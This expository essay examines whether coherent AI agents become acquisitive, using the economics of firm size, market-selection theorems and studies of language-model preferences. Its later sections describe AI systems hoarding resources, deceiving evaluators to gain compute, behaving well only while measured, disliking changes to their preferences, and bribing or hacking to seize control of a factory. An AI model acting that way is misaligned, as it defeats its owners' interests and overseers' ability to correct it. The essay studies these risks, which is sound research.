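A firm makes two decisions that are easy to confuse. One is how to make a given quantity at the lowest cost, and the other is what quantity to make. Suppose the cheapest way to make q units costs 100 + q², and each unit sells for 40. Profit is then

40q − (100 + q²)

| Units made | Lowest cost | Cost per unit | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 20.00 | 400 | 200 |
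| 20 | 500 | 25.00 | 800 | 300 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 33.33 | 1,200 | 200 |
| 37 | 1,469 | 39.70 | 1,480 | 11 |
| 40 | 1,700 | 42.50 | 1,600 | −100 |

The firm wastes nothing in any row, because it always uses the cheapest method for the quantity it makes. Profit peaks at 300 with 20 units. The 21st unit would cost 41 to make and sell for 40, and expanding to 30 units would lower profit to 200. A firm that cared only about profit would therefore turn down free advice on how to reach 30 units. A firm that wanted the lowest cost per unit would make only 10 units.

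The peak exists because each extra unit costs more than the last. Under constant returns to scale, doubling all inputs doubles output, so the cost per unit stays the same. If every unit costs 30 and sells for 40, each one adds 10 to profit, and the firm should grow without limit. In practice, a growing firm eventually affects the market. Suppose the price is 50 − q/10, where q is the number of units sold. At 100 units the price is 40 and profit is 1,000, while at 150 units the price is 35 and profit is only 750. So even a firm with constant returns can have a finite best size, because selling more lowers its price even though its cost per unit doesn't rise.

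Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, explained why a firm's own costs might rise as it grows. He argued that firms exist because using a market takes effort, such as finding prices and negotiating contracts, and organizing work internally saves some of that effort. But as a firm takes on more, its managers get overloaded and put resources to worse use. It should stop growing when organizing one more transaction internally would cost as much as leaving it to the market.

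Robert Lucas modeled this limit in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (1978). People differ in their talent for management, and each manager has less attention for each worker as the firm grows. In a simple version, a manager of talent t with n workers brings in 20 × t × √n, and each worker costs 10. The most profitable number of workers is then t². A manager twice as talented should run a firm four times as large, but the most profitable size is finite for every manager.

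### Dividends and managers who build empires

A firm that has reached its best size still makes money. If no further investment would earn more than the owners could get elsewhere, an efficient firm pays that money out to them, usually as a dividend, just as the ticket buyer returned its 18 leftover dollars. Efficiency therefore doesn't require an organization to keep everything it can, and mature companies do pay out large sums in this way.

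But managers often prefer to keep the money. Michael Jensen analyzed this conflict in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). He defined free cash flow as the cash left over after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Paying it out reduces the resources managers control, while growth tends to increase their power and pay, so managers may expand a firm beyond the size best for its owners. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, where cash-rich companies kept exploring for oil and buying unrelated businesses despite poor returns. He argued that debt helps because a firm that has promised to pay interest can't easily spend the money on something else.

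In the example with a price of 40, a manager who cared only about size could expand to 37 units and still report a profit of 11. The firm would make every unit by the cheapest available method, so production would involve no waste, but the owners would lose 289 of their 300 in profit. Growth here is a sign that the firm is serving the manager's goal at the owners' expense, and efficient production neither prevents nor causes that growth.

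### Why a finite firm can still want more

The strongest reply is that the limit applies to the firm, not its owners. The owners can use their 300 in profit to build a second factory. If the price stays at 40, two factories producing 20 units each earn 600 in profit, and ten earn 3,000. Shareholders may want very different things, but money helps with nearly all of them, so they can usually agree that more profit is better. Unlike a worker, they also don't have to give up their evenings to earn more, because they can hire managers.

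A firm with no wish to grow may still want other kinds of power. Suppose it could persuade a government to keep out foreign competitors, which would raise the price from 40 to 60. Its best output would rise to 30 units and its profit to 800. It would therefore spend up to 500 on lobbying, even though expanding to 30 units at the old price would have reduced its profit. The same calculation can favor fixing prices with rivals or dumping waste in a river.

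Competition and the law restrain these motives. If anyone can build an identical factory, people will keep building them until the price falls to 20. Each factory then makes 10 units at a cost of 200, sells them for 200, and earns nothing beyond what the owners' money could earn elsewhere, so nobody gains by building another. The law deters certain ways of making money with fines and prison terms. Neither restraint changes what the owners want, and firms also spend money to weaken both, much as a capped agent may have reason to request a higher cap.

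This reply is correct about profit, but it attributes the desire for more to a goal. Owners want more profit because they have uses for money, and they wanted it before the firm became efficient. A charity that runs a soup kitchen for one neighborhood can buy its vegetables as carefully as any supermarket without planning to open a second kitchen.

### What carries over to AI agents

An AI system that runs a factory must decide how much to produce and how to produce it cheaply, as any manager must. Being good at producing any given quantity cheaply doesn't determine which quantity it will aim for. If its developers tell it to maximize profit, it takes on the owners' desire for profit as well as the work of running the factory. It may then look for ways to influence prices and regulators as well as ways to save materials.

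The limits on size apply less well to AI systems. Managers in Lucas's model run out of attention, and Swedish lottery winners cut their hours because they would rather spend the time on other things. A system that could run thousands of copies of itself might supervise a much larger organization before its costs began to rise, and it might give up almost nothing by working around the clock. These differences matter a great deal if the system's wants never run out, but not if they run out as Carla's do.

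An AI agent may be more like Jensen's managers than like the firm itself, since it typically handles resources that belong to someone else. If its training rewarded results that are easier to get with a bigger budget, it might learn to keep money its owner would rather have back. Developers could try to counter this as owners do, by penalizing the system for every resource it keeps and rewarding it for what it returns.

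The analogy between firms and AI systems is weakest when it comes to restraints. A court can seize a company's assets and imprison its directors, and customers can go to a competitor. These threats work because even the largest companies depend on people who could refuse to cooperate. An AI system would face similar restraints only as long as people could detect what it was doing and take its resources away. Experience with firms is therefore a less reliable guide to AI systems that people can no longer overpower.

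## Whether competition favors acquisitive agents

Efficiency doesn't make a firm pursue growth, but competition may leave only the firms that grow. Similarly, even if coherence doesn't make AI agents acquisitive, the forces that make them coherent might. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, lists three such forces: an agent may correct its own inconsistencies, its makers may correct it or select a better one, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

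### An agent that corrects itself

Grace answers Shah's example of the twitching creature by pointing out that coherence can make some behavior more likely without ruling any out. An agent's coherence also depends on what goes on inside it. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a rest and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the couple that disagrees has a reason to settle the matter and drive off.

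Her main example is an agent that buys red balls with blue ones and is indifferent to buying at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls. If it is also indifferent to selling at any price in that range, a trader can repeatedly sell it a red ball for 15 and buy the ball back for 10, and the agent loses 5 blue balls each time. Grace expects that an agent that corrected this would end up valuing a red ball at, say, exactly 12 blue ones, and would be much less likely to end up with an unrelated goal. It would also waste less and so pursue balls more forcefully, much as a company gets more done once it stops cycling through three chief executives with different plans. Grace therefore thinks that pressure toward coherence is also pressure toward goal-directed behavior, and at least weakly toward risk.

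But making the agent consistent leaves its goals close to what they were. Suppose it wanted 20 red balls and had no use for more. It still wants only 20, and since it gives at most 12 blue balls for each, it will never trade away more than 240 blue balls for them. The risk lies with an agent that wanted as many red balls as possible, because the correction would make it better at getting them.

Correcting incoherence could change how much an agent wants if it already has conflicting wants about the amount. For example, an agent might want 20 balls when it thinks about storage and as many as possible when it thinks about trade. It could resolve the conflict either way, and either choice would be coherent. This doesn't settle whether limited wants would survive other kinds of reflection.

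The pressure may also be weak. According to AI Impacts, an agent can correct itself only if it detects the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. Grace notes that people still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years, but adds that computers have sometimes achieved much faster what took humans that long.

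Makers can correct an inconsistency that the agent itself has no reason to fix. Suppose an AI values red balls more on Tuesdays, which is coherent. If its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they could have done better. But the owner will correct the AI toward what the owner wants, and an owner who wants 20 balls has just as much reason to correct an AI that buys 21.

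### What markets select for

In the 1950s, Milton Friedman and other economists argued that firms that fail to maximize profits lose their resources to firms that do. Later economists tried to prove something similar about investors. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) summarizes this work, including Blume and Easley's first result from 1992. After the 1992 result, Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, let investors in their models choose how much to save.

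| Result | Main conditions | Who ends up with the wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Blume and Easley's result of 1992 | Everyone saves the same share of wealth | Whoever maximizes the expected logarithm of next period's wealth |
| Sandroni, 2000 | Everyone has the same discount factor | Those who predict accurately |
| Blume and Easley, 2006 | Complete markets, and total resources that stay within fixed limits | Those with the best combination of patience and accuracy |

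Markets are complete if people can trade on every possible event, for example by buying a contract that pays only if it rains next Tuesday.

The 2000 and 2006 theorems assume that every investor maximizes expected utility, including those with wrong beliefs. They therefore show which coherent investors prosper, but not whether coherent investors beat incoherent ones. The 1992 result covers investors who follow any rule, and it shows that coherence doesn't guarantee success. Some investors with rational rules lose everything to investors whose rules no rational person would use.

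### Two investors

Suppose two investors each start with $100 and earn 3 percent per period. Both get utility ln c from spending c dollars, but one has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.95. Blume and Easley (2008) explain in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that an investor with this utility function and discount factor d spends a fraction 1 − d of its wealth each period and invests the rest. So the patient investor spends 1 percent and the impatient one 5 percent.

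| Periods | Patient investor's wealth | Impatient investor's wealth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $100.00 | 1 |
| 10 | $121.50 | $80.50 | 1.5 |
| 50 | $265.20 | $33.70 | 7.9 |
| 100 | $703.50 | $11.40 | 62 |

The ratio after t periods is (0.99/0.95)^t, whatever return they both earn. *Asset Market Dynamics in Equilibrium Models with Heterogeneous Agents* (Beaumont, Culham and Kercheval, 2013) proves that share holdings follow the same pattern in a market with a single stock, where investors know nothing about each other's holdings or preferences. The most patient investors end up with all the shares.

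Neither investor is making a mistake. The impatient one spends more than the patient one in each of the first 40 periods, as it prefers, and never changes its plan. Competition can protect a naive present-biased agent from a money pump, but it doesn't stop a consistently impatient agent from becoming poor. Both investors are equally coherent, so selection here acts on patience and saving.

Patience can even make up for bad forecasts, as Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, points out. Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index:

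ln d − Σ p × ln(p/q)

The sum runs over the possible events in a period, where p is an event's true probability and q is the probability the investor gives it. The sum is zero if the investor's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Under the conditions of the 2006 result, any investor whose index is below the highest ends up with almost nothing. Suppose investors bet on a fair coin:

| Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Survival index |
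|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | −0.010 |
| 0.99 | 60% | −0.030 |
| 0.95 | 50% | −0.051 |
| 0.99 | 70% | −0.097 |

A patient investor who misjudges the coin's odds by 10 percentage points will outlast an impatient one who judges them correctly, but if the error is 20 points, the impatient one wins.

These results can fail in incomplete markets. Optimists may push the price of an asset so high that better-informed investors prefer to spend more now and save less. Blume and Easley explain that this is the best choice for these investors, even though it can drive them out of the market.

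### Strong wants and modest ones

The theorems come closest to favoring acquisitive agents when the economy grows without limit. Blume and Easley show that the shape of an investor's utility function then matters too. For example, suppose one investor has utility −1/c and a discount factor of 0.99, and a second has utility ln c and a discount factor of 0.98. The first, who is more patient, ends up with nearly everything if total resources stay constant, but the second does if they grow by 2 percent per period.

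This happens because the utility −1/c flattens faster. An investor who has it and expects to be rich later gains little from an extra dollar then, so it spends more now. Growth therefore favors investors whose marginal utility falls slowly. The losing investor still gets steadily richer, with its spending rising by about 1.5 percent per period, even as its share of the economy shrinks toward zero.

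The theorems don't cover satiable agents, because they assume that every investor always wants more. But suppose we add to the example an agent that starts with $100, spends $1 per period, and has no use for anything beyond that. If it leaves the rest invested at 3 percent, it will have about $1,296 after 100 periods, far more than the patient investor's $703.50. If it instead returns its surplus to its owner each period, it will still have $100. Its wants are equally modest in both cases, but selection favors the version that breaks ties by holding the most resources, as agent B could.

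The economists Dutta and Radner proved a similar result about firms in 1999. As Blume and Easley describe it, a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. Firms that keep more have a chance of surviving forever. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all the surviving old firms will eventually be ones that didn't maximize expected dividends. Competition can therefore favor firms that hoard money, even when this is bad for their owners.

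An agent that keeps $100 while others grow rich loses nothing it wants, as long as it can still buy what it needs. It may be worse off if richer agents bid up the price of something scarce, such as land or electricity, or use their wealth to take what it has.

### Whether AI systems would face this selection

Accumulating wealth can directly favor some AI systems over others only if they keep what they earn. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes a fully automated economy in which AI systems are capital, like machines, and their earnings go to people. Today, when rich people accumulate more capital, each unit earns less because there aren't enough workers to use it. Full automation would remove that constraint, so without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would eventually belong to the owners who save most and invest for the long run.

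In such an economy, selection favors patient owners. It affects the AI systems only through what owners ask of them, but a patient owner who wants to grow as fast as possible will probably ask for a system that pursues growth. Taxes could weaken the effect. In the two-investor example, taxing about 4 percent of the patient investor's wealth each period would keep it from growing faster than the other investor's.

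Competition could also favor acquisitive agents through copying. A system that could pay for its own copies would multiply according to its wealth, while one that depends on developers multiplies according to how useful they find it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models the case where AI systems design their successors but humans decide how much computing power each gets. Harris calls this allocation "fitness". Fitness doesn't have to rise over time, since systems could keep designing worse successors. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of unchanged copies of itself, the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach.

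Fitness in this model is whatever humans reward, so it could include returning unused resources. But humans reward what they believe they see, and Harris shows that if deceiving the evaluators adds to a system's fitness, evolution selects for deception as well as ability. A system that secretly kept resources and used them to improve its results might do better than an honestly restrained one. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective performance on well-defined tasks, but such tasks measure ability more easily than restraint, which includes what a system would do with opportunities that no test offers. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and any adjustment they make to human behavior.

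Buyers may reward long horizons even if AI systems never own anything. Suppose a project pays $100 when it is finished in 30 days. A system with a daily discount factor of 0.9 values that payment at about $4 today, so it would abandon the project for an immediate $5. At 0.99, it values the payment at about $74. If buyers pay more for long projects, developers have a reason to build systems that care about results at least 30 days ahead, unless an overseer uses its own foresight to evaluate each step, as in MONA.

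A buyer who needs a 30-day project done has no reason to pay for a system that cares about what happens afterward, because a system that cares only until the project ends can do the work just as well. But performance on 30-day projects doesn't reveal whether a system's horizon is 30 days or 30 years, so developers who select only for performance may get the longer horizon without intending to.

### Whether developers could select for restraint

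The best reason to think agents that don't hoard resources could compete is that developers and buyers decide which systems get copied, and hoarding costs them money. If two systems do the same job on a $1,000 budget, and one returns the $400 left over while the other keeps it, the buyer will prefer the one that returns it. Farmers have bred docile cattle for the same reason, even though docility might not help a wild animal survive. Developers can select for systems that finish the job, return what is left and stop, at least where they can check that the systems do so.

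But developers compete too, and restraint may cost them money. Suppose two developers start out equal, and one gives up 4 percent of its capital every quarter by turning down work that would require less restrained systems. After five years, the other will be about 2.3 times as large. A law that imposed the same cost on both would remove this disadvantage, but it would have to cover every serious competitor, including those in other countries.

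In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith takes the worry further. Even if people could give AI systems any values they liked, agents that pursue growth and power for their own sake, which he compares to locusts, might outcompete agents that care about things like beauty or preventing suffering. One answer is that an agent that cares about beauty can grow as fast as the locusts if it can wait, saving now and making beautiful things later. If it instead spends 1 percent of its wealth on beauty each period and the locusts spend nothing, then at equal returns the locusts will be 2.7 times as rich after 100 periods. The agent also has to refuse any methods of growth that its values forbid.

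Competition could favor acquisitive agents, but only if gains compound for a long time and nobody taxes, regulates or stops the agents that keep the most. For AI systems that own nothing and can't pay for their own copies, the more immediate pressure comes from what developers reward. Those rewards could favor restraint, provided developers can tell a restrained system from one that only looks restrained.

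## What measurements of language models show

Simple models can show that a coherent agent need not be acquisitive, but not whether real AI systems become more acquisitive as they become more coherent. Since early 2025, researchers have measured how consistent language models' choices are, and some have also measured what those choices imply about power, money, delay and change.

### Turning choices into utilities

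In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty. Five models were proprietary, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, and 18 were open, many from the Llama and Qwen families. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

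A model's answer can change when someone repeats a question, so the researchers asked each one several times, with the options in both orders. They then fitted a formula in which the utility of an outcome x is a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance that the model picks x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the kayak 84 percent of the time. The better the fitted curves predict the model's other choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

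Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models, as measured by scores on a general knowledge test, had more coherent preferences. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in less than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes, compared with 25 percent for a model that answers at random. The values that larger models placed on gambles were also closer to the gambles' expected utility.

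### Power, delay and change

Mazeika and colleagues measured interest in power by scoring each outcome on how much power it would give an AI, then correlating the scores with each model's utilities. For non-coercive power, the correlation was moderately positive but showed no trend with capability. For coercive power, the correlation fell as capability increased, and larger models tended to dislike such outcomes strongly, with some exceptions. Noise in the fitted utilities pulls any correlation toward zero, but larger models had less noise, so it is unlikely to have hidden a growing interest in non-coercive power.

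Mazeika and colleagues measured discounting by having models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices fit a hyperbolic curve much better than an exponential one. In hyperbolic discounting, money n months away is worth 1/(1 + kn) of its amount, for some constant k. Among models that gave consistent answers, the hyperbolic fit improved with capability. They infer that larger models put considerable weight on the distant future. If an exponential and a hyperbolic discounter both value money a month away at 90 percent of money now, the exponential discounter values $1,000 in 60 months at about $1.80, while the hyperbolic discounter values it at about $130.

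But a better hyperbolic fit doesn't establish a longer horizon, because the shape of the curve doesn't determine how steep it is. With k = 1, a hyperbolic discounter values the same $1,000 at about $16, while an exponential discounter with a monthly factor of 0.99 values it at $547. An agent that applies the same hyperbolic curve afresh each month will also reverse some of its plans, as Laibson's Naif did. In this respect, the models with the fewest circular preferences moved away from the economists' standard of consistency.

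The result on changing a model's preferences points more clearly toward the classic worry. When a model preferred a kayak to a horse, for example, Mazeika and colleagues described a future in which it preferred the horse, and measured how much the model liked that future. Larger models more consistently disliked futures that reversed their strongest preferences. They note that this doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values. Part of the trend may also come from larger models having less noisy preferences, since a small model with no definite preferences has little reason to dislike a reversal.

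### How much depends on the wording

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and labels, and placed questions after long software logs. These changes had little effect on the utilities measured for GPT-4o and its smaller version. The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it chose whichever was labeled A. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order. The researchers conclude that the model is indifferent between two options when it answers "A" in both orders, and averaging the two orders made the utilities fit better.

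This is a reasonable way to find out what a model prefers overall, but a trader acts on individual answers rather than averages. If GPT-4o also answers "A" at prices slightly above and below $3,000, a trader who controls the order of the options could buy its car for $2,900 and sell it back for $3,100. AI Impacts' agent with red and blue balls loses resources in the same way.

The order of options also affects measurements of time preference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports tests of 30 models at 10 time horizons. Several model families often switched between the short-term and long-term options when researchers reversed their order, especially at horizons of one to five years. Rewording the scenario shifted some models' preference for the long-term option by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed. A single figure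 for the time horizon of a model this sensitive would partly reflect the prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds similar sensitivity when researchers give language models the GARP test that economists apply to consumer choices.

Another problem is that forced choices hide indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in specific scenarios. The correlation between the two improved when models could give neutral answers only to the abstract questions. When they could give neutral answers in the scenarios, many consistently did, and the correlation dropped to around zero or below.

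### From answers to actions

A model gives up nothing when it chooses between "A" and "B", so k is zero in the earlier test for acquisition, V(B + g) − V(B) > k. The choice can show that the model ranks more power above less, but not that it would give up anything to get more. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would do better work when offered outcomes they ranked highly. They conclude that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate a model or affect what it does elsewhere.

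Describing a situation in more detail doesn't solve this problem. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) treats choices in detailed scenarios as revealed preferences, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that such choices are still hypothetical. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. The models included GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all much newer than those in Mazeika and colleagues' study.

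More capable models again made fewer circular choices. When they chose which questions to answer, the correlation between capability and circular choices was −0.67. Leaving out six models that strongly favored one position on the page weakened it to −0.60. For professional tasks, the same adjustment left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be chance.

The preferences that Wang and colleagues found have little to do with resources. More capable models more strongly preferred the shorter version of tedious tasks such as sorting words. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and preferred abstract reflection to practical advice. Given free time and a computer, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical pictures, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models did more in these sessions, but the sessions lasted at most 10 turns, and the study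 didn't test whether a model would stockpile anything.

Even when a model gives something up to make a choice, that choice can be misleading evidence of its preferences if the model has false beliefs about its options. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask a model for its beliefs and estimate its utilities separately. They find that models can fall observably short of maximizing expected utility.

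### Risk attitudes in portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, come closer to the subject of resources. They asked 12 models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks, and fitted each model's choices to

utility = average return − β × risk

All 12 models were risk-averse, with β ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. None favored an investment that was worse in both return and risk, and their rankings were almost never circular. But when the two investments were identical, many models nearly always picked the one in the same position. Adding a third, clearly worse investment also changed how strongly they preferred one of the first two over the other.

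Buchanan and Foster then trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to have different values of β. A perfect score in the last two columns of the table is 1.

| Version | Target β | Measured β | Rankings without circles | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.009 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Nearly indifferent to risk | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
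| More risk-averse | 0.0045 | 0.0046 | 0.958 | 0.800 |

The two trained copies are both highly consistent, yet their aversion to risk differs about fiftyfold. The experiment therefore shows in a real model, as the CARA example did in theory, that coherence doesn't determine attitude to risk. It doesn't show what would happen if consistency changed while the goal stayed the same.

### The "hot mess" paper

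All these studies measure whether a model's preferences fit together. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask instead whether a model makes the same mistake each time it attempts a task. Hägele and colleagues did the work in a fellowship program run by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the target, and variance is how much results differ between attempts. They call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". Suppose an agent should make 100 widgets and tries twice:

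| Widgets made | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 and 130 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 and 150 | 900 | 400 | 0.31 |
| 70 and 130 | 0 | 900 | 1 |
| 99 and 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all since superseded, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They ran each item at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even among attempts at the same question. The longer ones were about as accurate as the shorter ones but less consistent.

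Model size had a less regular effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed flat or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. In a separate test, tiny models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward a minimum. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

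In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objects that this definition has little to do with ordinary coherence. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, while the nearly perfect widget maker in the last row counts as completely incoherent. Another participant in the discussion points out that a good game player often has to randomize. Thornley's neutral agents are also designed to choose at random. One of the paper's authors agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name.

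Another author defended the main conclusion, arguing that an AI that secretly pursued its own goal would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, so its errors would show up as bias. This is right if researchers score the outcome that the AI is after. If they scored its methods instead, an AI that bribed a manager in one run and hacked a payroll in the next would show variance, even if it gained control of the same factory both times. RobertM also doubts that the test would detect an AI that behaves well while people are measuring it.

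Variance may rise with reasoning length because of the questions rather than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one can. Hägele and colleagues also note that their tasks had well-specified targets, and they expect bias to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. Their results are useful evidence about how models fail at tasks, but they are little evidence about whether a model with consistent preferences would prefer to have more resources.

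### Coherence in toy environments

In 2024, a small group of researchers tried to test the link between coherence and power-seeking directly, using artificial environments instead of language models. Each environment had 10 states and 4 actions per state, and every state had an action that kept the agent where it was. With one action per state, there are 4^10, or about a million, possible policies. The researchers defined a policy's coherence as

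chance of getting the policy by optimizing a random goal / chance of getting it by picking actions at random

A classifier trained to predict where a policy came from was used to estimate this ratio. If the classifier assigns an 80 percent probability to a policy having come from optimization, the policy's estimated coherence is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in place, followed by how many routes out of its states the agent used. Coherent policies tended to keep options open and travel to distant rewards.

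This apparent evidence that coherence brings power-seeking depends heavily on the definition used. A policy scores highly if it suits many randomly drawn goals, so the result is close to the counting theorems of Turner and colleagues. The researchers also argued that short-sighted policies tend to score low on their measure. If so, finding that coherent policies look far ahead would partly restate the definition. The study also compared agents that had a goal with agents that had none, rather than more and less consistent agents with the same goal.

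### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varies coherence while holding goals fixed. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compare models that differ in size, data and training, so a difference in goals could come from any of these. Buchanan and Foster change the goal and leave consistency roughly the same. Hägele and colleagues have come closest to changing consistency alone, in a side experiment that averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to each science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same, but the questions involved no resources that the model could acquire.

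A proper test could start by training some copies of a model toward the goal of as many widgets as possible, and others toward exactly 100, with leftovers returned. Within each group, researchers would make some copies more consistent by training them to answer every comparison as their own fitted utilities imply. The other copies would get the same amount of training, but with a share of the answers flipped at random. Researchers would then check on new questions that all copies in a group still had nearly the same utilities and skill, and differed only in how often their answers contradicted each other.

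Next, each copy would run a simulated workshop with money left over, chances to earn more at some cost, benefits that arrive only in later episodes, and an owner who announces a change of goal. Researchers would record what the copies did, not what they said they preferred. For acquisition, the two hypotheses predict:

| Goal | If coherence itself creates a desire for more | If coherence only helps agents get what they already want |
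|---|---|---|
| As many widgets as possible | Consistent copies gather more | Consistent copies gather more |
| Exactly 100 widgets | Consistent copies gather more | Consistent copies gather no more, and perhaps less |

The hypotheses predict different results only in the second row, so an experiment limited to agents with endless wants could not separate them. The same comparison would also work for time horizon, using copies whose goals cover only the current episode, and for resistance, using copies that are indifferent to a change of goal.

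This design can't test a model that contradicts itself about how much it wants, because such a model has no single goal to hold fixed. If it wants 100 widgets in some prompts and as many as possible in others, researchers could penalize the contradiction without rewarding either answer and see which one the model settles on. If models usually settled on the larger amount, pressure toward coherence would be making them more acquisitive even though coherence doesn't require it.
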